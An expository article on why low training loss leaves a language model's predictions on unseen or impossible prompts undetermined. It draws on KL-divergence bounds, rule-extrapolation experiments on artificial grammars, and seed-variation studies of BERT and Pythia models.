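# How language models predict on prompts unlike their training text

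## Next-token training and the terms used here

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each thing that could come next in a text. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), a standard textbook, traces the idea to Andrey Markov, who in 1913 classified 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin* as vowels or consonants and computed how likely a vowel was after the one or two letters before it. Today's large language models, such as GPT and Claude, are neural networks whose training begins with predicting what comes next in web-scale text. They usually predict well on text outside their training data because most new text resembles old text. The harder case is a prompt (the text a user supplies for the model to continue) that could not appear in the training text, or would appear only very rarely. The model still makes a prediction, but it isn't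 obvious what determines that prediction.

### Tokens, log loss and KL divergence

Models take text in as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The University of Washington's *Tokenization* slides describe a common way to build a vocabulary of tokens, called byte-pair encoding. It starts with single characters, finds the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds that pair as a new token, and repeats until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The single characters stay in the vocabulary, so a model can spell out a word that never occurred in training. Every prompt is therefore made of tokens already in the vocabulary, though their arrangement may be new.

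The probability of a whole text is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n) = p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\cdots p(x_n\mid x_1,\dots,x_{n-1})$$

This is an identity of probability theory and requires no assumptions about language. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from a corpus of 9,332 questions to a restaurant-finding system in Berkeley, using the simplifying assumption that each word depends only on the word before it. For the query "i want english food", the probabilities are 0.25 for starting with "i", 0.33 for "want" after "i", 0.0011 for "english" after "want", 0.5 for "food" after "english" and 0.68 for ending after "food". Their product is about 0.000031. The query is ordinary, but any particular sentence has a low probability, and a long one has an extremely low probability.

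Training adjusts the network's weights (the numbers inside it) to lower its log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over tokens. Suppose a source produces two-token weather reports. The first token is "heavy" or "light", each half the time. The second is "rain" with probability 0.8 and "snow" with probability 0.2. A half-trained model gives the correct probabilities for the first token but gives "rain" only 0.6. On the report "heavy rain", its loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.693 for the first token and −ln 0.6 ≈ 0.511 for the second, so 0.602 on average. The two losses add up to 1.204, which is −ln 0.3, where 0.3 is the probability the model gave to the whole report. Lowering the average loss on a corpus is therefore equivalent to raising the probability the model gives to that corpus.

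At each position during training, the model receives the real preceding tokens from the corpus rather than its own predictions for them, a method called teacher forcing. Pretraining therefore scores the model only on prompts that are the opening of some real passage.

No model can get the loss on the weather reports down to zero, because the second token is partly a matter of chance. A forecaster who knew the source's exact probabilities would still have an average loss of about 0.500 on it. That floor is the entropy of the source. The half-trained model's average is about 0.592, and the difference, 0.092, is its KL divergence from the source: the part of the loss that a better model could remove. *Unraveling Syntax* (2025) gives the general statement for a source $P$ and a model $Q$:

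$$\text{loss} = H(P) + \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q), \qquad \mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_s P(s)\log\frac{P(s)}{Q(s)}$$

Here $H(P)$ is the entropy and the sum runs over all texts $s$. Each text is weighted by how often the source produces it, so a low loss may not determine what the model predicts on texts the source never produces. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) divides the removable part into error from finite data and error from finitely many parameters.

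Nobody knows exactly where the floor lies for real text. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020), Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues fitted curves to the loss of increasingly large models and estimated the floor as the level where each curve flattened. For images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, they got nearly the same estimate whether they varied model size (3.12) or computing power (3.13). For language, they could not estimate a floor, even with data from the largest models of the day.

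Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) estimate the entropy of the source from above in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*. A model's expected loss can't fall below that entropy, so they train on more and more text and treat the falling losses as increasingly tight upper bounds, which converge best for short contexts. Some of the theory about unseen prompts assumes a model whose KL divergence is zero or nearly zero. Researchers can check this assumption for a small artificial language, but it is an idealisation for English.

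### What the source can produce and what the corpus contains

The source is a simplification. It is a single probability distribution over texts that stands in for everyone who writes and for every filter between them and the corpus. Its support is the set of texts with probability above zero. The weather source's support is four reports, none of which begins with "rain". The prompt "rain" therefore has probability zero, and the probabilities for what comes next are undefined because the formula divides zero by zero.

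The corpus is a finite sample from the source and is far smaller than the support. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, a corpus may contain "ruby" and "slippers" but, by chance, not "ruby slippers". They count 884,647 words in the works of Shakespeare, with a vocabulary of 29,066. That vocabulary allows about 844 million word pairs, so at most about one in a thousand can occur in the works at all. Absence from the corpus is therefore very weak evidence that the source could not have produced something, and a model that gave every absent pair zero probability would have infinite loss the first time one appeared.

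For natural language, it's not clear that many word sequences lie outside the support. Smith (2017), in *Probabilistic Language Models 1.0*, observes that the vast majority of word sequences are not good sentences but that almost any sequence is possible. For example, people post gibberish, and others quote it. Probabilities of exactly zero occur mainly in artificial languages with strict grammars. Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, treat tiny but nonzero probabilities as the more realistic case for large models.

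A prompt counts as novel if its wording, its structure or the situation it describes would be impossible or very rare in the training text. "Very rare" here means rare compared with ordinary texts of the same length, since any long text has a tiny probability. A string of random characters has new wording, while a routine planning application for a bungalow on Neptune could describe a new situation using only phrases that occur in thousands of council documents.

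Developers check a model on held-out text (text they kept out of training). When this text comes from the same source as the training text, the check measures what Reizinger and colleagues call statistical generalisation, which is whether good performance on the training text carries over to fresh samples of the same kind. For example, Jurafsky and Martin trained simple models on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested them on 1.5 million held-out words from the same newspaper. A model that ignored context had an average loss of about 6.9 per word, and one that used the two preceding words had a loss of about 4.7. Jurafsky and Martin give these figures as perplexities of 962 and 109, where perplexity is the exponential of the average log loss.

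A held-out sample of the *Journal*, however large, does not by itself show how well a model trained on the *Journal* would predict *King Lear*. The textbook also prints sentences sampled from models of Shakespeare and of the *Journal*. The two sets have no sentence in common and hardly a phrase, and the textbook calls such models "pretty useless as predictors" when training and test text differ that much. These models only counted short word sequences, so the result is weak evidence about how a modern network would do. Performance on text like the training text can still help predict performance on other text. When Henighan and colleagues tested networks on mathematics problems harder than those in training, the score depended mostly on how well the network did on the training kind of problem, and hardly on its size beyond that. They had to test the networks on the harder problems to learn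 this.

### Hypotheses and weights

A hypothesis is a rule that assigns next-token probabilities to every possible prompt, including prompts no one has written. Every trained network is a hypothesis in this sense. Its last step, the softmax, exponentiates each token's score and divides the result by the sum of all the exponentials. Exponentials are never zero, so every token gets a positive probability after any prompt. A network trained on the weather reports therefore assigns probabilities to what follows "rain", even though no report began with that word.

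Hypotheses are not the same thing as settings of the weights. Consider one hidden layer of a network, in which neuron $j$ has incoming weights $w_j$, an offset $b_j$ and outgoing weights $a_j$. For an input $x$ the layer contributes

$$\sum_j a_j\,\sigma(w_j^\top x + b_j)$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. Swap two neurons together with all their weights and the sum has the same terms in a different order, as *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) sets out. A layer of ten neurons has 3,628,800 such orderings, and all of them compute the same function. For some choices of $\sigma$ there is a continuous version too. With the ReLU function, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero, doubling a neuron's incoming weights and offset while halving its outgoing weights changes nothing.

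*Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) defines two networks as functionally equivalent when they give the same output on the whole input domain, and for language models that domain has to include the prompts nobody has seen. Agreement on the corpus is a much weaker condition. Two training runs can end with very different weights and still have arrived at one hypothesis, or they can have near-identical losses and have arrived at two. Inspecting the weights won't easily settle which, so in practice the way to find out is to compare predictions, and to do it on prompts where the candidates could differ. (Weights do matter if training continues. Reizinger and colleagues point out that two networks computing the same function can respond differently to further training.)

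### Base models, prompting and inductive bias

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes three stages of chatbot training. The first is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token in an enormous corpus. Developers then train the model on instructions paired with good responses, and after that on people's preferences between alternative responses. A base model is a model that has only been pretrained. It continues whatever text it is given, so it might follow a question with an answer or with more questions, since both are plausible continuations.

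Prompting a base model is a form of conditioning, which means fixing something as given and seeing what the model then predicts. If the prompt is "Q: Who wrote the book 'The Origin of Species'? A:", the likely next token is "Charles", and once "Charles" is added to the text, "Darwin" becomes likely. Repeatedly sampling a token from the model's probabilities and adding it to the text produces text of any length. The prompt fixes only the text, not the state of affairs the text describes. For example, next year's date at the top of a page is evidence that someone typed that date, but not necessarily that the page was written next year. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) proposes, as an approach to safety, treating a pretrained model as a predictor of the world and carefully choosing what to condition it on.

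In-context learning is when a model picks up a task from examples in the prompt. A user might enter several film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", and then a review for the model to label. Only the prompt and the resulting activity in the network change, while the weights stay the same.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a training procedure favour one hypothesis over another that fits the data equally well. Reizinger and colleagues liken it to a prior distribution over models, since training arrives at some of the equally good solutions more often than at others. In older models based on word counts, the designers specified this preference themselves. For example, the sample of counts that Jurafsky and Martin print from the Berkeley restaurant corpus has no case of "eat i" or "eat spend". One standard repair adds one to every count, which makes "i" and "spend" equally likely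 after "eat". Another repair, applied to the same counts, blends in how common each word is on its own. This makes "i" about nine times as likely as "spend", because "i" occurs 2,533 times in the corpus and "spend" 278 times. (The example is a bit loose, because the two repairs also change the probabilities of pairs that did occur.) In a neural network, the preference results from the architecture, the starting weights and the training algorithm together, and researchers mostly learn about it by experiment.

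Everyday observations can also fit more than one rule. Someone moves to a new street in mid-January and sees the bin lorry come on eleven Tuesdays in a row, with no public holiday in any of those weeks. The rule could be that it comes every Tuesday, or that it comes on the second working day of the week. In the week of Easter Monday, the lorry would come on Tuesday under the first rule and on Wednesday under the second. The eleven weeks support both rules equally, and another week without a holiday would too. If the newcomer puts the bins out for Tuesday that week, it is probably because the Tuesday rule came to mind first.

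## Why low loss leaves predictions on unseen prompts open

Log loss is an average over the texts a source produces, so a prompt the source never produces has no effect on it. To make this exact, fix a prompt length and let $P(x)$ be the probability that a text from the source opens with the prompt $x$. The chain rule splits the KL divergence between the source $P$ and a model $Q$ like this:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompts}} + \sum_{x:\,P(x)>0} P(x)\,\mathrm{KL}_x$$

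$\mathrm{KL}_{\text{prompts}}$ compares the probabilities that the source and the model give to the prompts. $\mathrm{KL}_x$ compares their predictions for everything that follows $x$. If $P(x)=0$, the sum has no term for $x$, so the model can predict anything after $x$ without changing the total. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) write the expected loss in much the same form in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, and also conclude that it does not restrict predictions at prompts of probability zero.

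Suppose two models predict the two-token weather reports perfectly, so both have a KL divergence of zero. After the prompt "rain", one model gives the usual probabilities for a second token, 0.8 for "rain" and 0.2 for "snow". The other gives the usual probabilities for a first token, 0.5 each for "heavy" and "light". Even a billion more reports would not distinguish the models, because no report begins with "rain". The source doesn't determine which model is right either, since it has no probabilities for what follows "rain" as a first token.

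Statisticians call a property of a model non-identifiable if even unlimited data would not determine it. A model's predictions after a prompt of probability zero are non-identifiable.

### A grammar with two rules

Reizinger and colleagues tested the argument on an artificial language, $a^nb^n$, where they knew exactly which prompts were impossible. Each sequence is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as "ab" or "aaabbb". The language is defined by a counting rule, that the numbers of a's and b's are equal, and an ordering rule, that no a comes after a b. The prompt "abaa" breaks the ordering rule, and no continuation can fix that, but a model could still obey the counting rule by adding "bb".

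Reizinger and colleagues trained a small transformer (the type of network behind most current language models) on all the sequences in the language up to length 256. They then prompted it with every string of eight a's and b's. Only five of those 256 strings can open a grammatical sequence, so the other 251 have probability zero. Averaged over 20 training runs with different random seeds, the transformer completed 43.7% of these 251 prompts in a way that obeyed the counting rule, up from zero before training. The loss did not favor balanced completions after these prompts, so the researchers attribute the preference to inductive bias.

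They also trained two other versions with an extra loss term for completions of ungrammatical prompts. The extra examples had one a or one b too many in the adversarial version, and equal numbers of a's and b's in the helpful version. The extra term scored only the completions, so neither version learned to produce the ungrammatical prompts.

| Training | Validation loss | Completions obeying the counting rule | Range over runs |
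|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 33.9% to 62.9% |
| Adversarial | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% to 0% |
| Helpful | 0.0199 | 83% | 63.4% to 100% |

The losses are close, though the helpful version's is a little lower. The ordinary and adversarial versions differ in loss by only 0.0008, which would not lead anyone to expect a fall from 43.7% to zero. The experiment shows that one small network can learn very different hypotheses at nearly the same loss. It's weaker evidence about what ordinary training produces, because the adversarial and helpful versions needed extra examples.

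In *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024) call this ability rule extrapolation, meaning that the model keeps following one rule of its training language after the prompt has broken another. They extended the test to six languages and five architectures, and no architecture was best on every language. In one of the languages, round and square brackets must both come in properly nested pairs. A prompt beginning ")[" breaks the rule for round brackets because it closes one that was never opened, but the model can still follow the rule for square brackets by closing the "[".

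### Prompts that are rare but possible

In natural language $P(x)$ is more often tiny than exactly zero, and the chain rule is still useful there. Every term in the split is zero or positive, so no single term can be larger than the total. If the total is at most $\varepsilon$, then

$$P(x)\,\mathrm{KL}_x \le \varepsilon, \qquad\text{and so}\qquad \mathrm{KL}_x \le \frac{\varepsilon}{P(x)}$$

Suppose a model is within 0.01 nats of the source (a nat is the unit of loss with natural logarithms) and a prompt has probability $10^{-9}$. The model's error on what follows the prompt can then be as large as 10 million nats. A model that spread its probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens would be off by at most ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats, per token. The bound would allow errors that large for more than 900,000 tokens in a row, so it doesn't constrain the model's predictions after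 this prompt.

A model could also make much more ordinary mistakes with almost no increase in its loss. Suppose the source always continues the rare prompt with "yes", while the model gives "yes" a probability of one in a million and "no" the rest. This error is 13.8 nats on that prompt, but it adds only $1.4\times10^{-8}$ nats to the total. The model could make the same mistake on more than 700,000 equally rare prompts before the errors added up to 0.01 nats. Testing on held-out text is unlikely to expose any particular one of these mistakes, since a sample of a million texts has about a one in a thousand chance of containing the prompt.

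The 0.01 nats in this example is for a whole text, but developers usually report loss per token. For texts of $n$ tokens, a difference in loss per token corresponds to a difference $n$ times as large in KL divergence (Cao and Vempala, 2025, *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*). A model 0.01 nats per token above the floor on 1,000-token texts would be 10 nats above it for a whole text, so the bound for a rare prompt would be a thousand times looser.

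Reizinger and colleagues use the same slack to prove that a nearly minimal loss doesn't guarantee in-context learning. They consider text from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple text generators that move between hidden states and emit a token at each step. An earlier theorem treats in-context learning on such text as inference about which generator produced the prompt, and it guarantees that a perfect model will give the right answer after enough examples. Reizinger and colleagues copy the perfect model and change its predictions only after prompts made of $n$ examples with a separator between them. After those prompts, they set the probabilities of the two most likely answers to their average, then move a little probability from the right answer to the wrong one. If the right answer had probability 0.7 and the runner-up 0.2, the altered model might give them 0.445 and 0.455.

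This makes the model's preferred answer wrong, but the cost is small because the source rarely produces text in that format. The altered model's KL divergence from the source is at most

$$\log\!\left(\frac{2}{1-\delta}\right) c^{\,n}$$

where $\delta$ is the size of the tilt (0.01 in the example) and $c$ is an upper limit, below one, on the chance of moving to a separator at any step. With $c=0.5$ and 20 examples in the prompt, the bound is less than a millionth of a nat.

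The proposition rules out explaining in-context learning by low loss alone. However, it uses a different altered model for each number of examples, and each model gives the wrong answer only slightly more probability than the right one. It also doesn't show that training would ever produce such a model. In practice, even small transformers with imperfect loss learn from examples in the prompt, which Reizinger and colleagues again attribute to inductive bias.

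Models that make nearly identical predictions can also have different internal representations. A language model represents the prompt as one vector and each possible next token as another, and it gives higher probability to tokens whose vectors align with the prompt's. In *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) take one such model and build a second by shuffling the token vectors and moving the prompt vectors to match. Each prompt keeps the same most likely token, but different tokens are now close together. Lengthening the token vectors makes both models give that most likely token nearly all the probability, so the KL divergence between them shrinks towards zero while the two arrangements stay as different as before. The researchers also found dissimilar representations in trained image classifiers that performed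 similarly well. If two language models with low loss represent what they learned differently, they seem likely to sometimes predict differently on a new prompt, though the theorem doesn't cover that.

### When low loss does help

The bound for a single prompt is pessimistic because it lets the model put all of its error in one place. People usually care about a whole population of prompts, such as the emails a company receives. Let $R(x)$ be the probability of a prompt in the new population, and suppose no prompt is more than $C$ times as likely there as in the training source. Then

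$$\sum_x R(x)\,\mathrm{KL}_x \;\le\; C\sum_x P(x)\,\mathrm{KL}_x \;\le\; C\varepsilon$$

so the mean error on the new prompts is at most $C$ times the error in training. For example, if one text in twenty from the source is a recipe, and a user's prompts are the openings of recipes like those, then $C$ is 20. A model within 0.01 nats of the source will be off by at most 0.2 nats on average over the recipes. That is a useful guarantee. If the user only ever enters one prompt, $C$ becomes $1/P(x)$ and the earlier bound returns. If any of the new prompts is impossible under the source, no finite $C$ will do.

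In *A Mathematical Exploration of Why Language Models Help Solve Downstream Tasks*, Saunshi, Malladi and Arora (2020) use this reasoning to explain why language models classify text well. Deciding whether a film review is positive is close to predicting the next word after "This movie is", and reviews make up a reasonable share of ordinary text. They predicted the sentiment of review sentences from a small GPT-2 model's probabilities for about 30 words. The predictions were right 82.6% of the time, and 85.4% with a suitable phrase added to the prompt. Their theorem bounds the classification error by a quantity that grows with the square root of $C\varepsilon$.

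Saunshi and colleagues also point out how large the error can be in the worst case. If the new prompts are a thousandth of the source's text, the model could have an error of $1000\varepsilon$ on them and none anywhere else. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ that is 10 nats, nearly as bad as the blind guesser's 10.8 on a single token. They think the errors of real models may be spread more evenly. If a model's errors didn't depend on the context, its error on the new prompts would be close to $\varepsilon$ instead of $1000\varepsilon$. But that is an assumption about how trained networks behave, and low loss doesn't imply it.

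Cao and Vempala prove a guarantee about longer stretches of text for recurrent networks, which read one token at a time and carry a memory forward. They show that minimising next-token loss, with a suitable network size, gives a model whose next $k$ tokens are hard to tell from the source's. Given an opening, no test up to a given size has more than a small average advantage in distinguishing the model's continuation from the source's. This helps explain why models write coherent paragraphs even though they are trained only to predict the next token. However, the average is over openings drawn from the source, so openings that the source rarely produces hardly affect it.

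Even on ordinary prompts, loss is fairly loosely related to usefulness. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) argues that low cross-entropy (another name for expected log loss) doesn't by itself predict how well a model trained on finite data will do on later tasks. Conversely, in one of its experiments, a model with a large KL divergence still succeeded under a procedure that samples several answers and keeps the best.

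### The objection that almost every long prompt is new

If low loss guarantees nothing about rare prompts, as these bounds suggest, it's hard to see why language models usually continue long prompts sensibly. Almost any prompt of a few paragraphs is a string that nobody has written before, and it is far rarer than the one-in-a-billion prompt above. Even four queries like "i want english food", each with a probability of 0.000031, have a joint probability of about $10^{-18}$ if they are independent.

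Most of these prompts are new strings of a familiar kind. For example, a tenant's email to a landlord about damp in the back bedroom is a new string, but the corpus contains plenty of similar emails. The bound for that single prompt is useless, but the bound for the population of emails to landlords works well, because such emails are not much more common among the new prompts than in the training text. Developers also measure performance on such prompts directly, since held-out text consists almost entirely of new strings of familiar kinds. However, the guarantee covers only the average over the population, so the model could still do badly on this particular email. The email may also belong to a narrower population, such as emails about damp written in rhyming couplets, for which $C$ is much larger and so the bound is weaker.

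Other prompts combine familiar parts in a new way, or are longer than anything in training. Examples include the ungrammatical prompts in the $a^nb^n$ experiment and a sum with more digits than any in the corpus. $C$ can be enormous or infinite for these prompts, so low loss doesn't guarantee good predictions on them, though models often predict adequately anyway. Tong and colleagues separate two cases. In the first, the task is familiar but the instruction is not. For example, a speaker of Indian English may write "please revert" to mean "please reply", but in programming text "revert" nearly always means "undo". In the second, the task as a whole is new but its steps are familiar. A model can carry out such a task one step at a time, although the errors add up.

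Examples in the prompt can make up for an unfamiliar instruction. Tong and colleagues gave Qwen3-235B addition problems with a multiplication sign in place of the plus sign, along with between 1 and 50 worked examples. The probabilities the model gave to the correct digits stabilized as the number of examples grew if the wrong sign was the same throughout, but kept fluctuating even after many examples if the sign varied from one example to the next. This fits the idea that consistent examples show the model which familiar task is meant.

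Their theorem for unfamiliar instructions has to assume a rule for extending predictions beyond the training text. The data can't supply this rule, so they take it from the architecture. They compared the rule with five small transformers trained on three arithmetic tasks. The networks represent instructions as points in a numerical space, so they could test instructions at increasing distances from familiar ones. With 64 examples in the prompt, the largest gap in probability between the networks and the rule averaged 0.10 at a quarter of the typical distance between familiar instructions, and 0.56 at four times that distance. More examples did not close the gap at the larger distances.

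Two other papers report success on unseen cases. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) describes small networks that recovered rules missing from their training data by inferring them from their consequences, and then wrote them down as part of their output. It presents this as proof that the ability is possible in principle, and leaves open whether it carries over to natural language. *Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that transformers on logical tasks often fit a simple function that interpolates between training examples. Adding an attention mask, which restricts which parts of the input the network can combine, was often enough for near-perfect performance on unseen true-or-false problems. Both results are evidence against the view that networks can only interpolate, but neither shows that low loss was responsible.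 The mask result is some evidence that it wasn't, because changing the architecture changed what the network did on unseen cases.

Some prompts describe situations no author was ever in, such as a planning application for a bungalow on Neptune. Any such application in the training text was most likely written as a joke. A model might continue the prompt as a joke or as a genuine council file. Models that differ on this can make the same predictions on all the real planning files and ordinary comic writing in the corpus, and spoof applications for Neptune are too rare to affect the loss either way. If the source produces the prompt at all, a perfect model of the source would continue it as the joke it probably is, so a user who wants the genuine file is asking for something other than an accurate prediction. A model's success with emails to landlords is very weak evidence about how it will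 continue this prompt.

A network uses the same weights for every prompt, so it can't easily change its predictions after one rare prompt and leave all the others alone. This is a fair reason to call the altered model in the in-context learning proof contrived, since it differs from the perfect model only on prompts in a single format. The adversarially trained transformers are harder to dismiss as contrived, because they broke the counting rule after every impossible prompt and still predicted the grammar about as well as the others. They needed extra training examples to do this, but the results of the 20 ordinary runs, which had no such examples, ranged from 33.9% to 62.9%.

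## Evidence from models trained alike

The 20 ordinary runs on $a^nb^n$ used the same architecture and training sequences but different random seeds. A seed is the number from which a program generates its random choices, and in a neural network it usually sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. On ungrammatical prompts, the runs differed widely in how often they balanced the a's and b's, though there is no obvious reason for either the starting weights or the order to matter there.

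The same comparison works for larger models trained on English. Researchers train several copies of a model with different seeds and check that they score about equally on held-out data. They then run a stress test, an evaluation on inputs chosen to distinguish hypotheses that ordinary held-out data cannot. If the copies' stress-test scores differ widely, the architecture and data did not fully determine that behaviour, and the differences come from the seed.

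### Underspecification

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data. Such models may behave very differently on other kinds of data.

Models also fail outside their training data when they rely on a feature that predicts the right answer only in similar data. One skin-lesion classifier relied on ink marks that doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The ink helped on held-out photographs, so every copy of that classifier should learn to use it and do worse on skin without ink. If the problem is underspecification, the copies should instead fail to different degrees or in different ways. D'Amour and colleagues therefore look at the spread of stress-test scores as well as the average. They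 ask whether the spread is large, whether ordinary scores fail to predict it, and whether it reflects systematic differences between the copies instead of noise.

They illustrate the problem with a standard model of an epidemic. If $I$ people out of $N$ are infected and $S$ are still susceptible, infections change at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \frac{I}{D}$$

where $\beta$ is the transmission rate and $D$ is the average number of days a person stays infectious. Early on, nearly everyone is susceptible, so infections grow exponentially at the rate $\beta - 1/D$. Case counts from those weeks determine only this difference. For example, a disease with $\beta = 0.2$ and $D = 10$ grows at 0.1 per day, and so does one with $\beta = 0.6$ and $D = 2$. In a city of a million people, the ten-day disease would peak at about 153,000 people infected at once, and the two-day disease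 at about 15,000.

When D'Amour and colleagues fitted the model to early case counts, the forecast depended on the value of $D$ the fitting program started from. A more precise fit would not have removed this dependence. Epidemiologists avoid the problem by using other data, such as how long patients stay infectious.

### Ordinary and stress tests side by side

The best-known language experiment is in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019). It used BERT, a 2018 Google language model that learns by filling in masked words instead of predicting the next one. The researchers fine-tuned BERT (trained it further on a particular task) 100 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Every run started from the same pretrained weights, so the random seed affected only the order of the examples and the starting weights of a small final layer that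 picks the answer.

The training examples came from a collection called MNLI, in which, for example, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him". A model can do well on MNLI by answering yes whenever the first sentence contains all the words of the second. The stress test, HANS, has pairs on which this shortcut fails. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor".

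All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on ordinary held-out pairs. On pairs with the subject and object swapped, they scored between 0% and 66%, where guessing would score 50%. McCoy and colleagues think that training can end at many points that fit the data equally well, and that the starting weights and the order of examples determine which one a model reaches.

They also guessed that the models might vary even more if the pretraining were repeated. D'Amour and colleagues did repeat it, training the larger version of BERT (340 million parameters, or weights) from scratch five times and fine-tuning each copy 20 times per task. They confirmed that performance on HANS depends on both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. They also tested for gender stereotypes. In one test, they took the model's similarity score for "a woman is walking" and "a doctor is walking", and subtracted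 its score for "a man is walking" and "a doctor is walking". They repeated this for many professions and correlated the differences with the percentage of women in each. A high correlation means that the model relies heavily on the association between gender and profession.

| Task | Ordinary test | Stress test | Range on stress test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (McCoy and colleagues) | 83.6% to 84.8% correct | Subject and object swapped | 0% to 66% correct |
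| The same task and models | 83.6% to 84.8% correct | A phrase added, as in "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" | 4% to 76% correct |
| How similar two sentences are (D'Amour and colleagues) | 0.87 to 0.90 correlation with human ratings | Correlation with women's share of each profession | 0.3 to 0.7 |
| Whom a pronoun refers to (D'Amour and colleagues) | 96.0% to 96.5% correct | Correlation with women's share of each profession | 0.26 to 0.51 |

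Ordinary accuracy hardly predicted how much a model relied on gender. The rank correlation between the two was 0.21 for sentence similarity and 0.08 for pronouns, so a developer who picked the most accurate model would still know very little about its stereotypes.

D'Amour and colleagues also tested the five pretrained copies on the StereoSet benchmark before any fine-tuning. Each item has a gap that can be filled with a stereotyped, an unstereotyped or a nonsensical option. The copies' overall scores spanned 3.35 points, a wider range than that of the top six models on the public leaderboard, which differed in size, architecture and training data. The copies varied more in how often they chose the stereotype than in how well they avoided nonsense. Underspecification would produce this pattern, because avoiding nonsense is closer to the task the copies were trained on.

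Some of the spread between seeds arises because the test set is finite. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) describes 1,000 fine-tunings of the smaller BERT on a paraphrase task. The standard deviation of their error rates was 0.80 percentage points, but with unlimited test examples it would be an estimated 0.21. Small differences between seeds on a single benchmark therefore mean very little, but a range from 0% to 66% is much too wide to explain this way.

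The difference also shows up in the models' weights. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes a follow-up by Juneja and colleagues on the same 100 models. They sorted the models into basins, which are regions of weight settings separated by settings with higher loss, and got essentially the same division as sorting by HANS score. Models in one basin made some use of grammar, while those in the other mostly ignored word order.

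### Repeating the pretraining of next-token models

Results from BERT are only indirect evidence about base models that predict the next token. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence. It adds pretraining runs for five sizes of the Pythia model family, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, for a total of ten runs per size. All the runs used the Pile, a collection of English documents with about 300 billion tokens.

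At each model size, accuracy hardly depended on the seed, except in two runs at 410 million parameters in which the loss spiked and accuracy fell. Van der Wal and colleagues conclude that pretraining is "largely stable".

Two runs can have the same accuracy but get different questions right. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement between runs with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two runs agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. On school science questions, kappa ended at about 0.5. If the runs chose each of four options equally often, they would pick the same answer about 62.5% of the time. This is less agreement than the similar accuracies suggest, but small models guess on many of these questions, so the disagreements needn't reflect different rules.

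Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities themselves. They took five of the ten runs at each size and 4,662 tokens of held-out text from the Pile. At each token, they computed the KL divergence between two runs' predictions, then averaged over tokens and pairs of runs. They found four phases:

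| Training steps | What the models learn | Divergence between runs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 16 | Almost nothing; every token is about equally likely | Hardly changes |
| 16 to 256 | How common each word is, regardless of context | Falls sharply |
| 256 to 2,000 | How to use context | Rises sharply |
| After 2,000 | How to use longer contexts | Falls slowly in larger models and hardly at all in the smallest |

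The rise after step 256 is surprising because the loss kept falling. The runs were getting closer to the source but further from each other. Suppose half of all letters open with "Dear Sir" and end "Yours faithfully", and the other half open with a name and end "Yours sincerely". Two runs that don't use the opening to predict the ending both give each ending a probability of 0.5, so their predictions are identical and their loss on the last word is 0.693. Later, one run learns to give "faithfully" 0.9 after "Dear Sir", and the other learns to give "sincerely" 0.9 after a name, but each still gives both endings 0.5 after the other opening. Each run's loss has fallen to about 0.40, while the KL divergence between them has risen from zero to about 0.44.

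With more training, both runs should learn the whole rule and agree again. This seems to be roughly what happened in the larger models, but the smallest models ended training about as far apart as they began.

The runs agreed least on rare tokens. On these, they diverged more at the end of training than at the start, when they agreed only because each run gave every token about the same probability. The runs agreed more on function words such as "the" than on nouns and adjectives. These results fit the argument that low loss constrains common cases more than rare ones, but they do not test it directly, because Fehlauer and colleagues sorted by the rarity of the token to be predicted, and a rare token can follow an ordinary prompt.

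Seeds matter very little for some kinds of knowledge. In *From Parallels to Divergence*, Deng and Steinert-Threlkeld (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on 96 artificial languages, with three seeds for each language. They tested 34 points of grammar, each with 100 pairs of sentences per language. A model passed a pair if it gave the grammatical sentence a higher probability than an altered version, after adjusting for length.

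Four tests of word order had an average accuracy of 100.0%. That allows at most 14 errors in 28,800 comparisons, so accuracy can barely have varied with the seed. The averages are less informative about the seed's effect on the harder tests. For example, the models averaged 68.7% on how to mark "John" in phrases built like "John's destruction of the city". That average could come from three mediocre runs per language or from two good runs and one very bad one.

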